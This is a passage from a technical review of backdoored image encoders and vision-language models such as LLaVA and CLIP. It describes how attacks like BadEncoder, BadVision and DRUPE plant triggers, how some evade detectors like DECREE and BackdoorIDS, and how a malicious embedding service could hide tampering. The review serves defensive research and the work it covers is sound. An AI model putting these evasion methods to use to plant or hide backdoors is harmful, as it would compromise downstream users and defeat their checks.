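Over eight benchmarks, the trigger caused an average relative error of 77.6%. The 35.1% figure overstates the system's performance, because more than a third of the questions in the two question-answering benchmarks had yes-or-no answers. LLaVA got 54% of those right, little better than guessing, and 14.73% of the rest.

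The older attack, BadEncoder, carried over less reliably. When Liu and Zhang adapted it to the same two systems, it succeeded about 99% of the time with EVA but only 2.2% on average with CLIP. It also damaged the CLIP encoder so badly that LLaVA's caption score on ordinary images fell from 91.2 to 3.5. These results are compatible with the rates above 99% that Jia and colleagues reported for CLIP, because a classifier only needs the embedding to fall on the right side of a boundary, whereas a language model receives a much longer and more detailed output from the encoder. Liu and Zhang suggest that CLIP, which is smaller than EVA, lacked the capacity to learn the backdoor and keep its normal function. They also limited the white square's total strength to that of their own faint pattern, which may have weakened the older attack.

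A backdoored encoder can compromise systems that its maker never saw. Liu and Zhang created one in eight hours. When they moved it from the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA to the 13-billion-parameter version without further training, the attack's success rate stayed at 100%.

Fine-tuning did not remove this backdoor either. After three passes over 30,000 clean photographs, the average success rate was still 94.17%. This result is not directly comparable with that of Sha and colleagues, who used a different attack on a much smaller encoder. But it means that a supplier of weights may sometimes be able to target both users who freeze the encoder and users who fine-tune it.

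Liu and Zhang note that pictures often change as they spread online, which may destroy the faint trigger. In one of their examples, a driving assistant that should wait at a red light advises the driver to keep going when the trigger is present. To cause that on a real road, an attacker would probably have to alter the camera's digital images, because a pattern this faint would not survive as a sticker. A website that accepts uploads is an easier target if it doesn't compress or resize the pictures too heavily.

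There is still little evidence on backdoors in the encoder alone. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on vision-language models, lists ten representative attacks, and only one of them, BadVision, changes just the image encoder. In the benchmark's own experiments, the attacker instead adds poisoned examples, about 1% of the total, to the data used to fine-tune the whole model. A small patch in the image usually failed under those conditions. It made LLaVA refuse to answer 0% of the time, compared with 97.3% for a pattern blended across the whole image. The small patch's failure is weak evidence about what a malicious supplier could do, because a supplier can train the encoder directly.

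*Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) plants backdoors in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. After the user fine-tuned the model on clean data, the attack's average success rate was 95.3% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, and 79.8% on real robots. An earlier attack, BadVLA, reached 31.7% and 36.6%. Unlike the supplier of an image encoder, this attacker supplies the whole model and can put the backdoor in whichever parts fine-tuning changes least.

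## What a user can inspect in downloaded weights

A user who downloads an encoder has all of it, including any backdoor, and can examine it for as long as they like. Checking the download for harmful code takes the least work. Searching the weights for a trigger takes more, and retraining them to remove one takes the most.

### File formats and bundled code

A user can guard against malware in a pickle file by choosing safetensors instead. The deep-learning library PyTorch also has a `weights_only` setting for reading pickle files, which accepts arrays of numbers and other simple data and refuses to import anything else.

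If a library such as timm lacks the code for an encoder's design, the model's repository may supply it, and the user must switch on an option such as `trust_remote_code` to run it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Users can therefore usually avoid custom code, and those who need it can read it before running it. Automatic tools are a poor substitute for reading. Bandit, a program that looks for risky Python, flagged 7.7% of those repositories, but 78% of its warnings concerned `assert` statements, which are usually harmless.

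Hugging Face also scans uploaded files with a general malware scanner, a pickle scanner and services from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. If none finds a problem, the site labels the model "Safe". Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues tested this label, with the site's permission, in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). They uploaded files that exploited flaws they had discovered in two model-loading libraries. Two of the files were in a format that none of the scanners supported, and the site labelled both "Safe". The Protect AI and JFrog scanners also flagged harmless models.

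Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs in the spring of 2026 and watched what each one did to the computer. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, where they made up about one in 2,600 of the models tested. One gave its author remote control of the victim's computer, and people downloaded it 108 times in the three days before the researchers detected it.

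Four existing scanners caught 29%, 56%, 80% and 93% of the 41 malicious models. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught 56%. These rates may be too high for all four scanners, because they exclude any malicious model that Ali and Case also missed.

Users nevertheless find such measures reassuring. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. When shown code for loading a model with Keras, another deep-learning library, they rated their comfort at 4.5 out of 10 on average with its "safe mode" off and 7.8 with it on. Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer treats safe mode as a security boundary. Thirty-nine of the 53 said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a hub with built-in scanners. The researchers recruited participants through social media and direct contact, so the figures are only a rough guide to what practitioners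 think.

A "Safe" label is no evidence against a backdoor in the weights. The scanners look for code that could harm the user's computer, and Ali and Case's tool flags a model only if it does something harmful while running. An encoder with a backdoor only performs the same sort of arithmetic as a clean one and returns an embedding, so it can pass all of these scans.

### Why guessing fails and gradients help

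A user could look for a backdoor in the weights by pasting patterns onto images and checking how the embeddings change. Suppose the encoder takes images of 32 by 32 pixels and the trigger is a square of 10 by 10, as in the main BadEncoder test. The square can go in 23 × 23 = 529 positions. Each of its 100 pixels has three colour values from 0 to 255, so there are 256³⁰⁰ ways to colour it, a number with 723 digits. In practice, the user doesn't know the trigger's size or shape either.

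Trying a few obvious patterns is still worthwhile. Testing a plain white square in every position takes only 529 attempts and would have exposed BadEncoder's trigger. But if the obvious patterns do nothing, the user learns very little, because an attacker can choose any other pattern.

White-box access allows a much better search for triggers, called trigger inversion. The user pastes a random pattern onto some images and measures how far the resulting embeddings are from what a working trigger would produce. The user then uses the gradient to adjust all of the pattern's colour values at once. After a few hundred repetitions, the pattern may work like the attacker's trigger.

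### Detectors made for classifiers

Neural Cleanse, an early detector based on trigger inversion, was designed for complete classifiers. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier put every image in that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, it is probably the attacker's target. Neural Cleanse converts this difference to an anomaly index and flags the classifier as backdoored if the index is above 2.

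Neural Cleanse checks each class for a backdoor. An encoder has no classes, so Jia and colleagues applied the method to classifiers built on their backdoored encoders. The anomaly index was 1.940 for traffic signs, 1.340 for house numbers and 1.251 for STL10, all below the detection threshold of 2, so Neural Cleanse missed all three backdoors.

Feng, Tao and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* with one backdoored encoder, whose reference image showed the digit one. The index was 2.18 for a house-number classifier, but only 1.23 for STL10 and 1.49 for traffic signs. They concluded that the method fails when the attacker's class is not among the classifier's labels. This would be a serious limitation, because someone checking an encoder for general use does not know which task the attacker targeted.

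That explanation is incomplete, because Neural Cleanse missed all three of Jia and colleagues' classifiers even though they had the attacker's class among their labels. The two house-number results, 1.340 and 2.18, fall on opposite sides of the threshold for much the same attack. A low index on a downstream classifier is therefore weak evidence that the encoder is clean.

Jia and colleagues also tried MNTD, which trains one network to recognise backdoors in others. They trained it on 200 clean and 200 backdoored examples. Its accuracy on 20 downstream classifiers was 50%, no better than guessing. A version adapted to encoders reached 52%, but was tested on only six encoders.

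More examples might improve MNTD, whose inventors used up to 2,048 clean models and 2,048 backdoored ones. But Feng and colleagues cite 48 hours as the time needed to create one backdoored encoder by contrastive training, so making 2,048 of them one after another would take more than 11 years. Anyone with enough machines to do it faster could probably train their own encoder instead of downloading one.

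### How DECREE examines an encoder directly

Feng and colleagues' detector, DECREE, appeared in 2023 and needs neither a classifier nor labels. It relies on a side effect of attacks like BadEncoder, which pull the embeddings of all triggered images towards that of one reference image and so make them nearly identical to one another.

Feng and colleagues measured this on 1,024 random photographs. With a clean encoder, the average cosine similarity between the photographs' embeddings was 0.22, and adding the trigger raised it only to 0.29. With a backdoored encoder, the trigger raised it from 0.24 to 0.99. DECREE searches for a small pattern that has this effect:

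1. The user takes a batch of ordinary images and creates a random trigger. The trigger consists of a pattern t and a mask a. The mask gives each pixel a number between 0, which keeps the original picture, and 1, which replaces it with the pattern.
2. The program stamps the trigger onto every image x, producing x′ = (1 − a)·x + a·t.
3. It runs the stamped images through the encoder and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs.
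4. It uses gradients to adjust a and t, shrinking the mask as far as possible while keeping the average similarity above 0.99.
5. When the search ends, it adds up the numbers in the mask and divides by the number of pixels. If the result is below 0.1, it reports a backdoor.

A clean encoder can also produce nearly identical embeddings if a pattern covers enough of every picture. DECREE therefore classifies the encoder by the size of the pattern. BadEncoder's white square replaces 100 of 1,024 pixels, or 0.098 of the picture, which is just below the threshold. The search may find a smaller pattern that works equally well.

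Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders, including versions of CLIP. It detected 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones. In the three it missed, the attacker had tied the trigger to captions instead of a reference image. Checking a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds. Neural Cleanse and a similar tool took 2 to 10 minutes, after more than an hour of training a classifier for them to check.

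When few encoders contain backdoors, even a low error rate on clean encoders can make most positive results false. Suppose a hub has 10,000 encoders and ten of them contain backdoors. At the rates in this test, DECREE would flag all or nearly all of the ten, along with about 180 clean encoders. A positive result is therefore a reason to investigate an encoder further, but does not by itself justify accusing the supplier.

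DECREE needs some images to work on. Feng and colleagues normally used a small part of the encoder's training data, but DECREE also separated clean from backdoored encoders when they used images from a different dataset, and they had no access to CLIP's training data. Huang and colleagues, whose BackdoorIDS examines incoming images instead of the weights, argue that relying on training data makes DECREE unsuitable for encoders from outside suppliers, but this objection seems too strong given those results.

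### Backdoors that DECREE can miss

A backdoor does not have to make embeddings nearly identical, because the user's classifier may assign a large region of embedding space to the attacker's class.

Feng and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how DECREE works and trains the encoder to keep triggered images apart. The smallest pattern DECREE could then find had a size of 0.14, so DECREE reported no backdoor. The attack's success rate on STL10 fell from 99.9% to 69.9%, which is still high enough to be dangerous. They took the drop as a sign that DECREE is robust, since the attacker had to give up some success to avoid detection.

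DRUPE, a 2024 attack, avoids the problem more systematically. It makes the embeddings of triggered images resemble those of ordinary images and spreads them over a wider part of the target class's region. Its developers report that it evaded two leading defences for self-supervised encoders in tests on five datasets. *Backdooring Self Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) presents a later attack that works by poisoning the training images. This attack was also difficult to detect, both with methods made for classifiers and with methods made for encoders.

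It is less clear whether DECREE can detect triggers that cover the whole picture. Feng and colleagues warn that it may fail on them. However, *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) applied it to encoders for 224-by-224-pixel images, one clean and the others backdoored with several kinds of trigger, including blended and warped pictures. The patterns DECREE found in the backdoored encoders were about ten times smaller than the one in the clean encoder. DECREE can evidently detect some whole-image triggers, perhaps because a small patch often activates the same backdoor.

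Researchers still use DECREE to test new attacks. Jin and colleagues ran it in November 2026 with the original threshold and 400 optimisation steps. Their backdoor does almost nothing until the user fine-tunes the encoder, so scanning the released file would probably find little. A user who fine-tunes an encoder should therefore scan it again afterwards.

There is more evidence on trigger inversion in complete models, thanks to TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA. In each round, competing teams tried to identify the backdoored models in a collection. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. Results varied between teams even on the same models. In one image-classification round in 2020, three teams scored 0.91, 0.88 and 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is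 guessing and 1 is perfect. According to the report, the method also needs a lot of computation and careful tuning, and it works less well when several triggers lead to the same class or when a trigger looks like a normal part of a picture.

### Repairing an encoder without finding the trigger

Since a scan can miss a backdoor, a cautious user might try to remove one even without any sign of it. The fine-tuning test by Han and colleagues was part of a comparison of eight removal methods, each using clean images equal to 4% of the training data. The table gives the average results for five of them.

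| Repair | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.30% | 97.67% |
| Fine-tuning | 68.17% | 17.54% |
| Removing suspicious neurons (Fine-Pruning) | 69.64% | 20.99% |
| Cancelling the trigger that DECREE finds | 68.71% | 78.10% |
| Copying into an empty network (MEDIC) | 65.79% | 13.95% |
| Copying guided by mutual information (MIMIC) | 76.77% | 8.14% |

The result for DECREE is a reason not to rely on a detected trigger to remove a backdoor. The pattern a detector finds can be close enough to the real trigger to reveal the backdoor, but too different for the user to remove the backdoor by training against that pattern.

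Han and colleagues' own method, MIMIC, creates a new encoder with the same design as the suspect one but random weights, then trains it to imitate the suspect encoder on clean images. The new encoder can still acquire the backdoor, even though it starts without one and is never trained on images containing the trigger. When Han and colleagues trained it only to reproduce the final embeddings and minimize the usual contrastive loss, the attack worked 69.04% of the time.

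Han and colleagues therefore also trained the new encoder to imitate, layer by layer, which parts of each picture the old one responds to. They gave more weight to layers whose output has high mutual information with the final embedding. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It was highest in the last layers for clean pictures but low in every layer for triggered ones. From this, they inferred that the last layers hold most of what is worth copying.

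MIMIC's effect on accuracy varied by task, although the average in the table shows no loss. Accuracy rose by 6.6 and 7.5 percentage points on house numbers and fell by 2.0 to 3.8 points in the other four combinations. These losses are still much smaller than those from fine-tuning in most cases. Part of the remaining 8.14% is ordinary error rather than an effect of the backdoor.

MIMIC may be hard to use on the encoders people download. The results in the table come from a ResNet18 trained on at most 105,000 images. For CLIP, 4% of the training data would be 16 million images. MIMIC also starts again from random weights, which discards the expensive training that made the encoder worth downloading. A user with a modest collection of images may not be able to recover the encoder's quality by imitation.

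### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The detectors described so far look for traces that known attacks leave. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can plant a backdoor in some models without leaving a usable trace.

Training involves random numbers, so an honest trainer and a dishonest one each produce a range of possible models. Let D be any test that takes a model and answers 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every D that runs in a reasonable time, the difference

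| Pr[D(honest model) = 1] − Pr[D(backdoored model) = 1] |

is close to zero. "Reasonable" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The definition has a black-box and a white-box version, according to the access that D has.

#### What the 2022 proofs cover

The black-box construction works for any classifier. The attacker adds a component that changes the answer if the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature scheme is secure, it is infeasible without the key to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The construction does not help an attacker who hands over the weights because, as *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out, anyone who inspects them can easily find the component that checks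 signatures.

For white-box access, Goldwasser and colleagues have proofs for two simple kinds of model. One is a network with a single hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed. An honest trainer draws each hidden unit's list of weights g from a standard bell curve in many dimensions, and a dishonest one changes the distribution slightly:

honest: g ~ N(0, I)

backdoored: g ~ N(0, I + θννᵀ)

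Here ν is a secret direction with only a few non-zero entries, and θ is a small constant. The backdoored weights vary slightly more along ν than along other directions. The attacker activates the backdoor by adding a multiple of ν to the input, which raises the values of many hidden units at once. A user who knew ν could easily check for the extra variation, but without knowing ν they would have to search for it among an enormous number of sparse directions.

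Statisticians call this problem sparse PCA. Its difficulty follows from the planted clique conjecture, which holds that no efficient algorithm can find a moderately large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network.

The other kind of model uses random Fourier features. It passes the input through many random waves and trains only a linear classifier on the results. The proof assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard, which follows from the hardness of lattice problems, a common assumption in cryptography. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers.

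Collins (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this second construction with two ordinary Python libraries for scientific computing, so an attacker would not need specialised cryptographic software. Statistical tests of both the weights and the outputs detected no difference from clean models.

The value of that backdoor to an attacker is less clear. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) observe in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that somebody without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the Fourier-feature model at least as well as the attacker's do, so the hidden backdoor gives its owner no special power.

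#### Whether the proofs reach modern encoders

The 2022 white-box proofs do not cover encoders like CLIP or DINOv3. The proofs depend on a single hidden layer of random weights with a known distribution, while these encoders have many layers of weights learned from data. Three papers from 2026 try to address this limitation.

Bogdanov and colleagues extend the guarantee to deep networks, including ones that output embeddings. The first layer must be a random matrix that compresses the input and stays fixed during training. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers, as pixel values are. The supplier can then choose the random matrix together with a secret vector z, such that x and x + z have almost the same embedding for every input x.

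This guarantee is stronger in one respect than those of 2022, because it holds even against a test with unlimited computing power. If the first layer turns n input values into m outputs, no test can distinguish the two kinds of network with an advantage of more than roughly √(m/n). Honest networks also contain pairs of different inputs with almost the same embedding, so finding such a pair would not prove tampering. Finding one without knowing z is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

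Adding z hides a change to an image, whereas BadEncoder moves the image to a class the attacker chooses. An attacker might use z to make an altered picture match the original in an image search. However, published encoders normally train their first layer along with the rest, so the theorem does not apply to them.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) backdoor familiar image classifiers, including ResNets and vision transformers, by adding a sparse signal to the weights and covering it with random noise. They prove, assuming that sparse PCA is hard, that no efficient test can distinguish the result from a clean model with similar noise added. The attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR10 and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Eggen and colleagues object that the comparison is artificial, because ordinary training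 does not produce weights with this noise. Their own attack on similar networks avoids the noise, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

Neither of these attacks changes the encoder. Choudhary and colleagues leave it frozen and alter the layers that turn its embedding into a class, and in Eggen and colleagues' finished model only the output layer differs from the clean version. The backdoor would therefore affect only users who download the complete classifier, because those who take just the encoder f and train their own classifier h would discard the part that contains it.

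If their cryptographic assumptions hold, these proofs rule out an efficient detector that works on every kind of network, but not a reliable detector for backdoors in modern image encoders. Attacks such as DRUPE have no comparable guarantee of going undetected, so a better detector might catch them.

#### Defences that skip detection

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest making backdoors harmless without finding them, and consider three ways to do it. In one, the supplier could prove mathematically that it ran an agreed training procedure with random numbers it did not choose alone. This suits a customer who rents computing power to run their own training procedure, but not one who relies on the supplier's expertise to design it.

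The user could instead continue training the model to try to disrupt the backdoor. The signature-based backdoors can survive this, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the white-box ones can.

The third option is to run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and combine the predictions. This can mask a trigger that changes the input only slightly, but the user needs to know roughly how large the change is. Hiding a bright square that replaces a tenth of the picture would take so much noise that the classifier could no longer recognise the rest.

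## What a user can test when only embeddings are returned

A customer of an embedding API sends an image and receives a list of numbers. They have no file to scan or compare with another copy, and they cannot compute gradients. The encoder may also change after they test it.

The customer can still send any image, including many altered versions of the same one, and keep every embedding returned. They also have their own classifier h and data.

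In principle, a user could estimate gradients and use them for trigger inversion. With 50 test images and 100 random directions, each step would take 10,000 calls. 400 steps would take four million calls and cost about $480 at Google's listed price of $0.00012 per image for Gemini Embedding 2. But DECREE's published results come from exact gradients, and estimated gradients are much noisier.

Two detectors avoid the problem by checking each incoming image instead of the encoder. They can flag a trigger when somebody uses it, but they cannot show beforehand that an encoder has no backdoor.

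### DeDe rebuilds the picture from its embedding

If an encoder has a backdoor triggered by a white square, it gives a stop sign with that square on it an embedding like that of a "priority road" sign. A picture rebuilt from that embedding should therefore look different from the one the customer sent. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) tests for this difference with a decoder, a network trained to convert embeddings back into images.

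An embedding discards too much detail for the decoder to work from it alone, so the decoder D also receives v(x), a few small patches of the original picture. Training minimises the average of

|x − D(f(x), v(x))|²

over a collection of ordinary, unlabelled images. The patches normally cover 10% of the picture during training but only 1% when DeDe checks a new image, which forces the decoder to rely on the embedding. DeDe flags the image if the error is more than 1.5 times the average training error.

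This is cheap to do through an API. Hou and colleagues trained the decoder on 50,000 images in about 71 minutes on one GPU. The encoder always receives the whole picture, so the customer buys each image's embedding only once, which comes to $6 for all 50,000 at Google's price. After that, each check uses an embedding the customer was buying anyway.

Hou and colleagues tested a decoder trained on STL10, a different dataset from those used to plant the backdoors. The decoder caught 97.2% of triggered images for BadEncoder, 92.1% for DRUPE and 72.1% for BadCLIP, an attack on CLIP that optimises the trigger's appearance. It wrongly flagged 2.8%, 7.9% and 27.9% of clean images, respectively.

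The two rates add up to 100% in each case, and half of the test images carried a trigger, so DeDe must have flagged almost exactly half of all the images. This suggests that its cut-off was fitted to the test set. A real customer does not know how many images carry a trigger. When only 1% of the images carried one, DeDe caught 96.5%, 95.5% and 88.0% of the triggered images and wrongly flagged 8.2%, 8.3% and 19.3% of the clean ones.

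### BackdoorIDS covers the picture patch by patch

BackdoorIDS, by Huang and colleagues, needs no decoder and no other images. It looks for the sudden change in the embedding when enough of a trigger disappears from view:

1. The program divides the picture into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and covers them one at a time, in random order. It stops after three quarters of the 256 patches, because even a clean picture gives erratic embeddings when almost nothing is left of it. This produces about 192 versions.
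2. The encoder returns an embedding for each version.
3. The program averages the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, among the first five embeddings. It multiplies the result by 5 for small encoders or by 50 for large ones such as CLIP.
4. It uses this number as the radius for DBSCAN, an algorithm that puts points in one group if a chain of short steps connects them. If the embeddings do not all fall into one group, the program flags the picture.

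The embedding of a clean picture changes in small steps throughout, so the embeddings form one group. When a trigger is present, the first few embeddings are nearly identical, which makes the radius tiny. The later jump is larger than this radius, so the algorithm does not group the embeddings before and after it together.

Huang and colleagues compared the two detectors on five backdoored encoders, using 5% triggered images:

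| Attack | BackdoorIDS: triggered images caught | BackdoorIDS: clean images flagged | DeDe: triggered images caught | DeDe: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 95.8% | 17.4% | 89.0% | 18.5% |
| DRUPE | 82.8% | 19.2% | 69.9% | 20.9% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 70.2% | 25.3% |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% | 55.1% | 28.0% |
| BadVision, in LLaVA | 97.0% | 23.8% | 7.0% | 29.7% |

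DeDe did much worse in the BadVision test than in its developers' own tests. Huang and colleagues trained its decoder on STL10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles that differ greatly from the varied scenes it had to reconstruct in the BadVision test. A customer could train the decoder on photographs like their own, so the 7% result may understate what DeDe can do.

BackdoorIDS has its weakest result on DRUPE, but that result understates the protection it gives, because only about half of the triggered images it missed would have produced the attacker's class.

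The false alarms are a bigger problem. If the customer rejects every flagged image, BadEncoder's success rate on house numbers falls from 99.5% to 4.5%, but accuracy on ordinary images also falls, from 79.1% to 65.7%. Suppose a customer with a CLIP-like encoder classifies 10,000 images a day and one of them carries a trigger. BackdoorIDS will probably flag that image, but it will also flag about 2,600 clean ones.

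#### The price through an API

Checking 10,000 images a day takes about 1.92 million calls. At Google's price this costs $230 a day, compared with $1.20 for the embeddings alone. Future AGI's price page *Amazon Nova 2 Multimodal Embeddings v1.0*, verified in May 2026, lists Amazon's Nova model at $0.00006 per image, half as much as Google's. The same checks would then cost $115 a day, or about $42,000 a year.

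A coarser grid of 8 by 8 patches needs only 48 versions per image, which cuts the cost to $58 a day with Google and $29 with Amazon. When Huang and colleagues tried this grid on BadCLIP's vision transformer, the share of triggered images caught fell from 95.8% to 86.4%, but false alarms on clean images fell from 25.8% to 6.7%. The coarse grid is probably the better choice for most customers. They could also check only the images that something important depends on.

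BackdoorIDS also failed to recognise triggered images when Huang and colleagues compressed the same test images to a JPEG quality below 40 out of 100.

#### Cleaning the picture before sending it

Some defences alter the image itself, so they need only one call to the encoder and no access to its weights. SampDetox adds noise to an image, then restores it with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it reduced BadEncoder's success rate from 99.5% to 11.4%, but reduced BadCLIP's on the vision transformer only from almost 100% to 46.6%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 8 to 16 percentage points in the four classification tests.

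### What a service can do that a published file cannot

DeDe and BackdoorIDS both assume that the encoder treats every request alike. In the experiments it did, because the researchers ran the encoders themselves. A dishonest service could look at each request before deciding how to answer.

A malicious service could easily recognise BackdoorIDS, because the test sends 192 partly covered versions of one picture from one account. The service could respond with embeddings that change smoothly from one version to the next. It could also spot a customer who tries a white square in every position, and return clean embeddings until the test is over. DeDe is harder to recognise because it uses only ordinary pictures.

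Seeing the customer's images also helps an API supplier carry out the attack. A publisher of backdoored weights has to guess which reference image the user's classifier will recognise, while an API supplier can wait until the customer sends training images and use one of those. The supplier can tell that a picture shows a "priority road" sign without having the labels.

#### Silent changes

A supplier can add a backdoor to an embedding API after the customer has finished testing, then remove it once it has been used. Google publishes a version name and a release date for Gemini Embedding 2, which helps customers plan for announced changes, but they can't use a version name to check that the weights have stayed the same.

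Customers can check for unannounced changes by saving the embeddings of a set of test images, resending the images from time to time, and comparing the new embeddings with the old ones. A set of 1,000 images costs 12 cents per run at Google's price. This could expose a supplier who switches to an encoder retrained as in BadEncoder, even if none of the test images contains the trigger, because the retraining also slightly changes the embeddings of ordinary images.

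Small differences can also have innocent causes, such as new hardware or less precise arithmetic, so a change is a reason to ask the supplier for an explanation. The method cannot detect a backdoor that was there from the first day, because the stored embeddings already come from the backdoored encoder. It also misses code that swaps the embedding only when it detects a trigger, since the embeddings of the test images do not change.

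It is therefore also worth keeping the embeddings of real images, so that after a suspicious decision the customer can send the image again and check whether the service now returns a different embedding. At four bytes per number, an embedding of 3,072 numbers takes about 12 kilobytes, so 10,000 images a day produce about 123 megabytes.

#### One customer treated differently

A supplier can also limit the backdoor to one account. If two customers send the same images and get different embeddings, that doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because an honest provider may also have reasons to give them different embeddings.

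One such reason is theft. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defence against customers who try to copy an encoder through its API. It relies on the observation that a thief needs embeddings of many kinds of image, while a customer with one task needs only a small part of the embedding space.

B4B divides the space into 4,096 regions, or buckets, and tracks the share c of them that each customer's embeddings have reached. It then adds random noise to the embeddings, with a standard deviation of

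σ(c) = λ (exp( ln(α/λ) · c/β ) − 1)

In the main experiments, α is 1, β is 0.8 and λ is one millionth. A customer who has reached 30% of the buckets gets noise of about 0.0002, which is harmless. At 80% the noise is 1, and noise of about 0.5 was already enough to reduce classifiers in these experiments to guessing. Queries for each of three ordinary classification tasks reached less than 30% of the buckets after 50,000 queries, while varied photographs from ImageNet reached about 80% after 100,000.

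A thief could spread the queries over several accounts, so B4B also transforms the embeddings differently for each account. It may shuffle the numbers, insert constants or apply a random affine transformation, which multiplies the embedding by a matrix and adds a fixed vector. A customer's classifier trained on the transformed embeddings works about as well as one trained on the originals. With the affine transformation and the noise, accuracy on CIFAR10 was 90.24%, compared with 90.41% without any defence.

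Two customers of such a service cannot compare their embeddings directly, but they could first fit a linear map from one customer's embeddings to the other's, using images that both have sent. Dubiński and colleagues tested this as a way for thieves to combine accounts and found that the map did not match the embeddings perfectly. The match was worst when B4B converted the embeddings to strings of zeros and ones, even with 10,000 shared images. A map might still be accurate enough to reveal that one customer's stop sign had been embedded as a "priority road" sign, but only if the customers happened to compare a picture containing the trigger.

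B4B also hinders honest auditors. An auditor who tests the encoder thoroughly sends a wide range of pictures, just as someone stealing it would, so the returned embeddings become noisier as the audit goes on. The noise could also interfere with BackdoorIDS, which depends on small distances between the first few embeddings. DeDe should still work if the embeddings undergo a fixed transformation, because its decoder can learn to reverse it.

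### How much a spot check can reveal

A customer whose provider claims to host a published encoder has a better basis for comparison, because they can run the same images through a downloaded copy. If the two embeddings differ noticeably for a share p of the images, the chance that n randomly chosen images reveal at least one difference is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of images affected | Comparisons needed for a 95% chance of detection |
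|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

A host that has replaced the whole encoder with a cheaper one is therefore easy to catch, but one that tampers with 1 image in 10,000 has a better than 90% chance of passing a check of 1,000 images. The calls are cheap, since 30,000 would cost $3.60 at Google's price. However, the customer also needs a trusted reference, which they do not have for a closed encoder.

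The calculation also holds only if the checked images are a random sample of those on which the host might cheat, and with a backdoor they usually are not. If the attacker puts the white square on a stop sign next month, none of today's sample contains it. Then p is zero for the images available to check, and the formula gives zero however large n is, so matching embeddings of ordinary pictures cannot rule out the backdoor.

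Customers can learn more from a reference copy by choosing which images to compare. If a wrong decision has caused harm, comparing the service's embedding of the image involved with the copy's may be more informative than 30,000 random comparisons. Customers could also run the copy on every image that matters, but they would then be hosting the encoder themselves and have little need for the service.

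### Ways to establish which encoder answered

Comparing the returned embeddings with those from a reference copy of the encoder is a simple test for model substitution. An encoder normally returns the same embedding for the same picture, apart from small numerical differences. Substitution is harder to test for in a language model that picks its words partly at random, because the same question can produce different answers.

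The customer can therefore compute, for each picture, the distance

dᵢ = 1 − cos( f(xᵢ), s(xᵢ) )

where f is the published encoder and s is the service. They then need to know how large the distances get for innocent reasons. Running f locally with different numerical precision and different ways of resizing the pictures gives a rough range. If the service's distances are well outside it, the service is probably not running f as promised.

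A test of the average distance can miss rare tampering. If one embedding in 10,000 is completely wrong, with a distance of 1, the average rises by only 0.0001. The customer should also check the largest distances.

If the service shuffles the numbers in every embedding the same way, the distances above become meaningless, but the similarity between any two of its embeddings stays the same. The customer can use these similarities as a fingerprint instead, and 100 pictures give 4,950 of them to compare with those from the published encoder. This does not work for every transformation in B4B, because a general affine transformation changes the similarities too.

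#### Recognising an encoder from final answers

Sometimes a user sees only the labels from a system that somebody else built. To identify the encoder inside, Fu and colleagues start with a chosen photograph. For each candidate encoder, they construct images that look nothing like the photograph but have nearly the same embedding under that encoder. If the system gives one candidate's images the same label as the photograph much more often than it does the other candidates' images, that candidate is probably the encoder inside.

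Fu and colleagues tested this method on 18 classification services, built from six encoders and three datasets. It identified the right encoder for 16 and returned no result for the other two. It could distinguish two encoders with the same ResNet-50 architecture, one from Microsoft and one from Hugging Face. It also identified the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA from seven candidates. When the researchers removed the right encoder from the candidate list for six services, the method wrongly identified another encoder for one of them.

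The test cannot identify any encoder from a list of fewer than five candidates. It identifies a candidate only if that candidate's score is more than 1.7 standard deviations above the average of all the candidates' scores. With N candidates, a score can be at most (N − 1)/√N standard deviations above the average, which is 1.5 for four candidates. A user with fewer than five suspects would have to add other encoders to the list to make at least five.

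A provider could also block the method for a while by compressing incoming images as JPEGs. This defeated it in both services Fu and colleagues tried, until they enlarged the images before sending them.

#### Attested hardware

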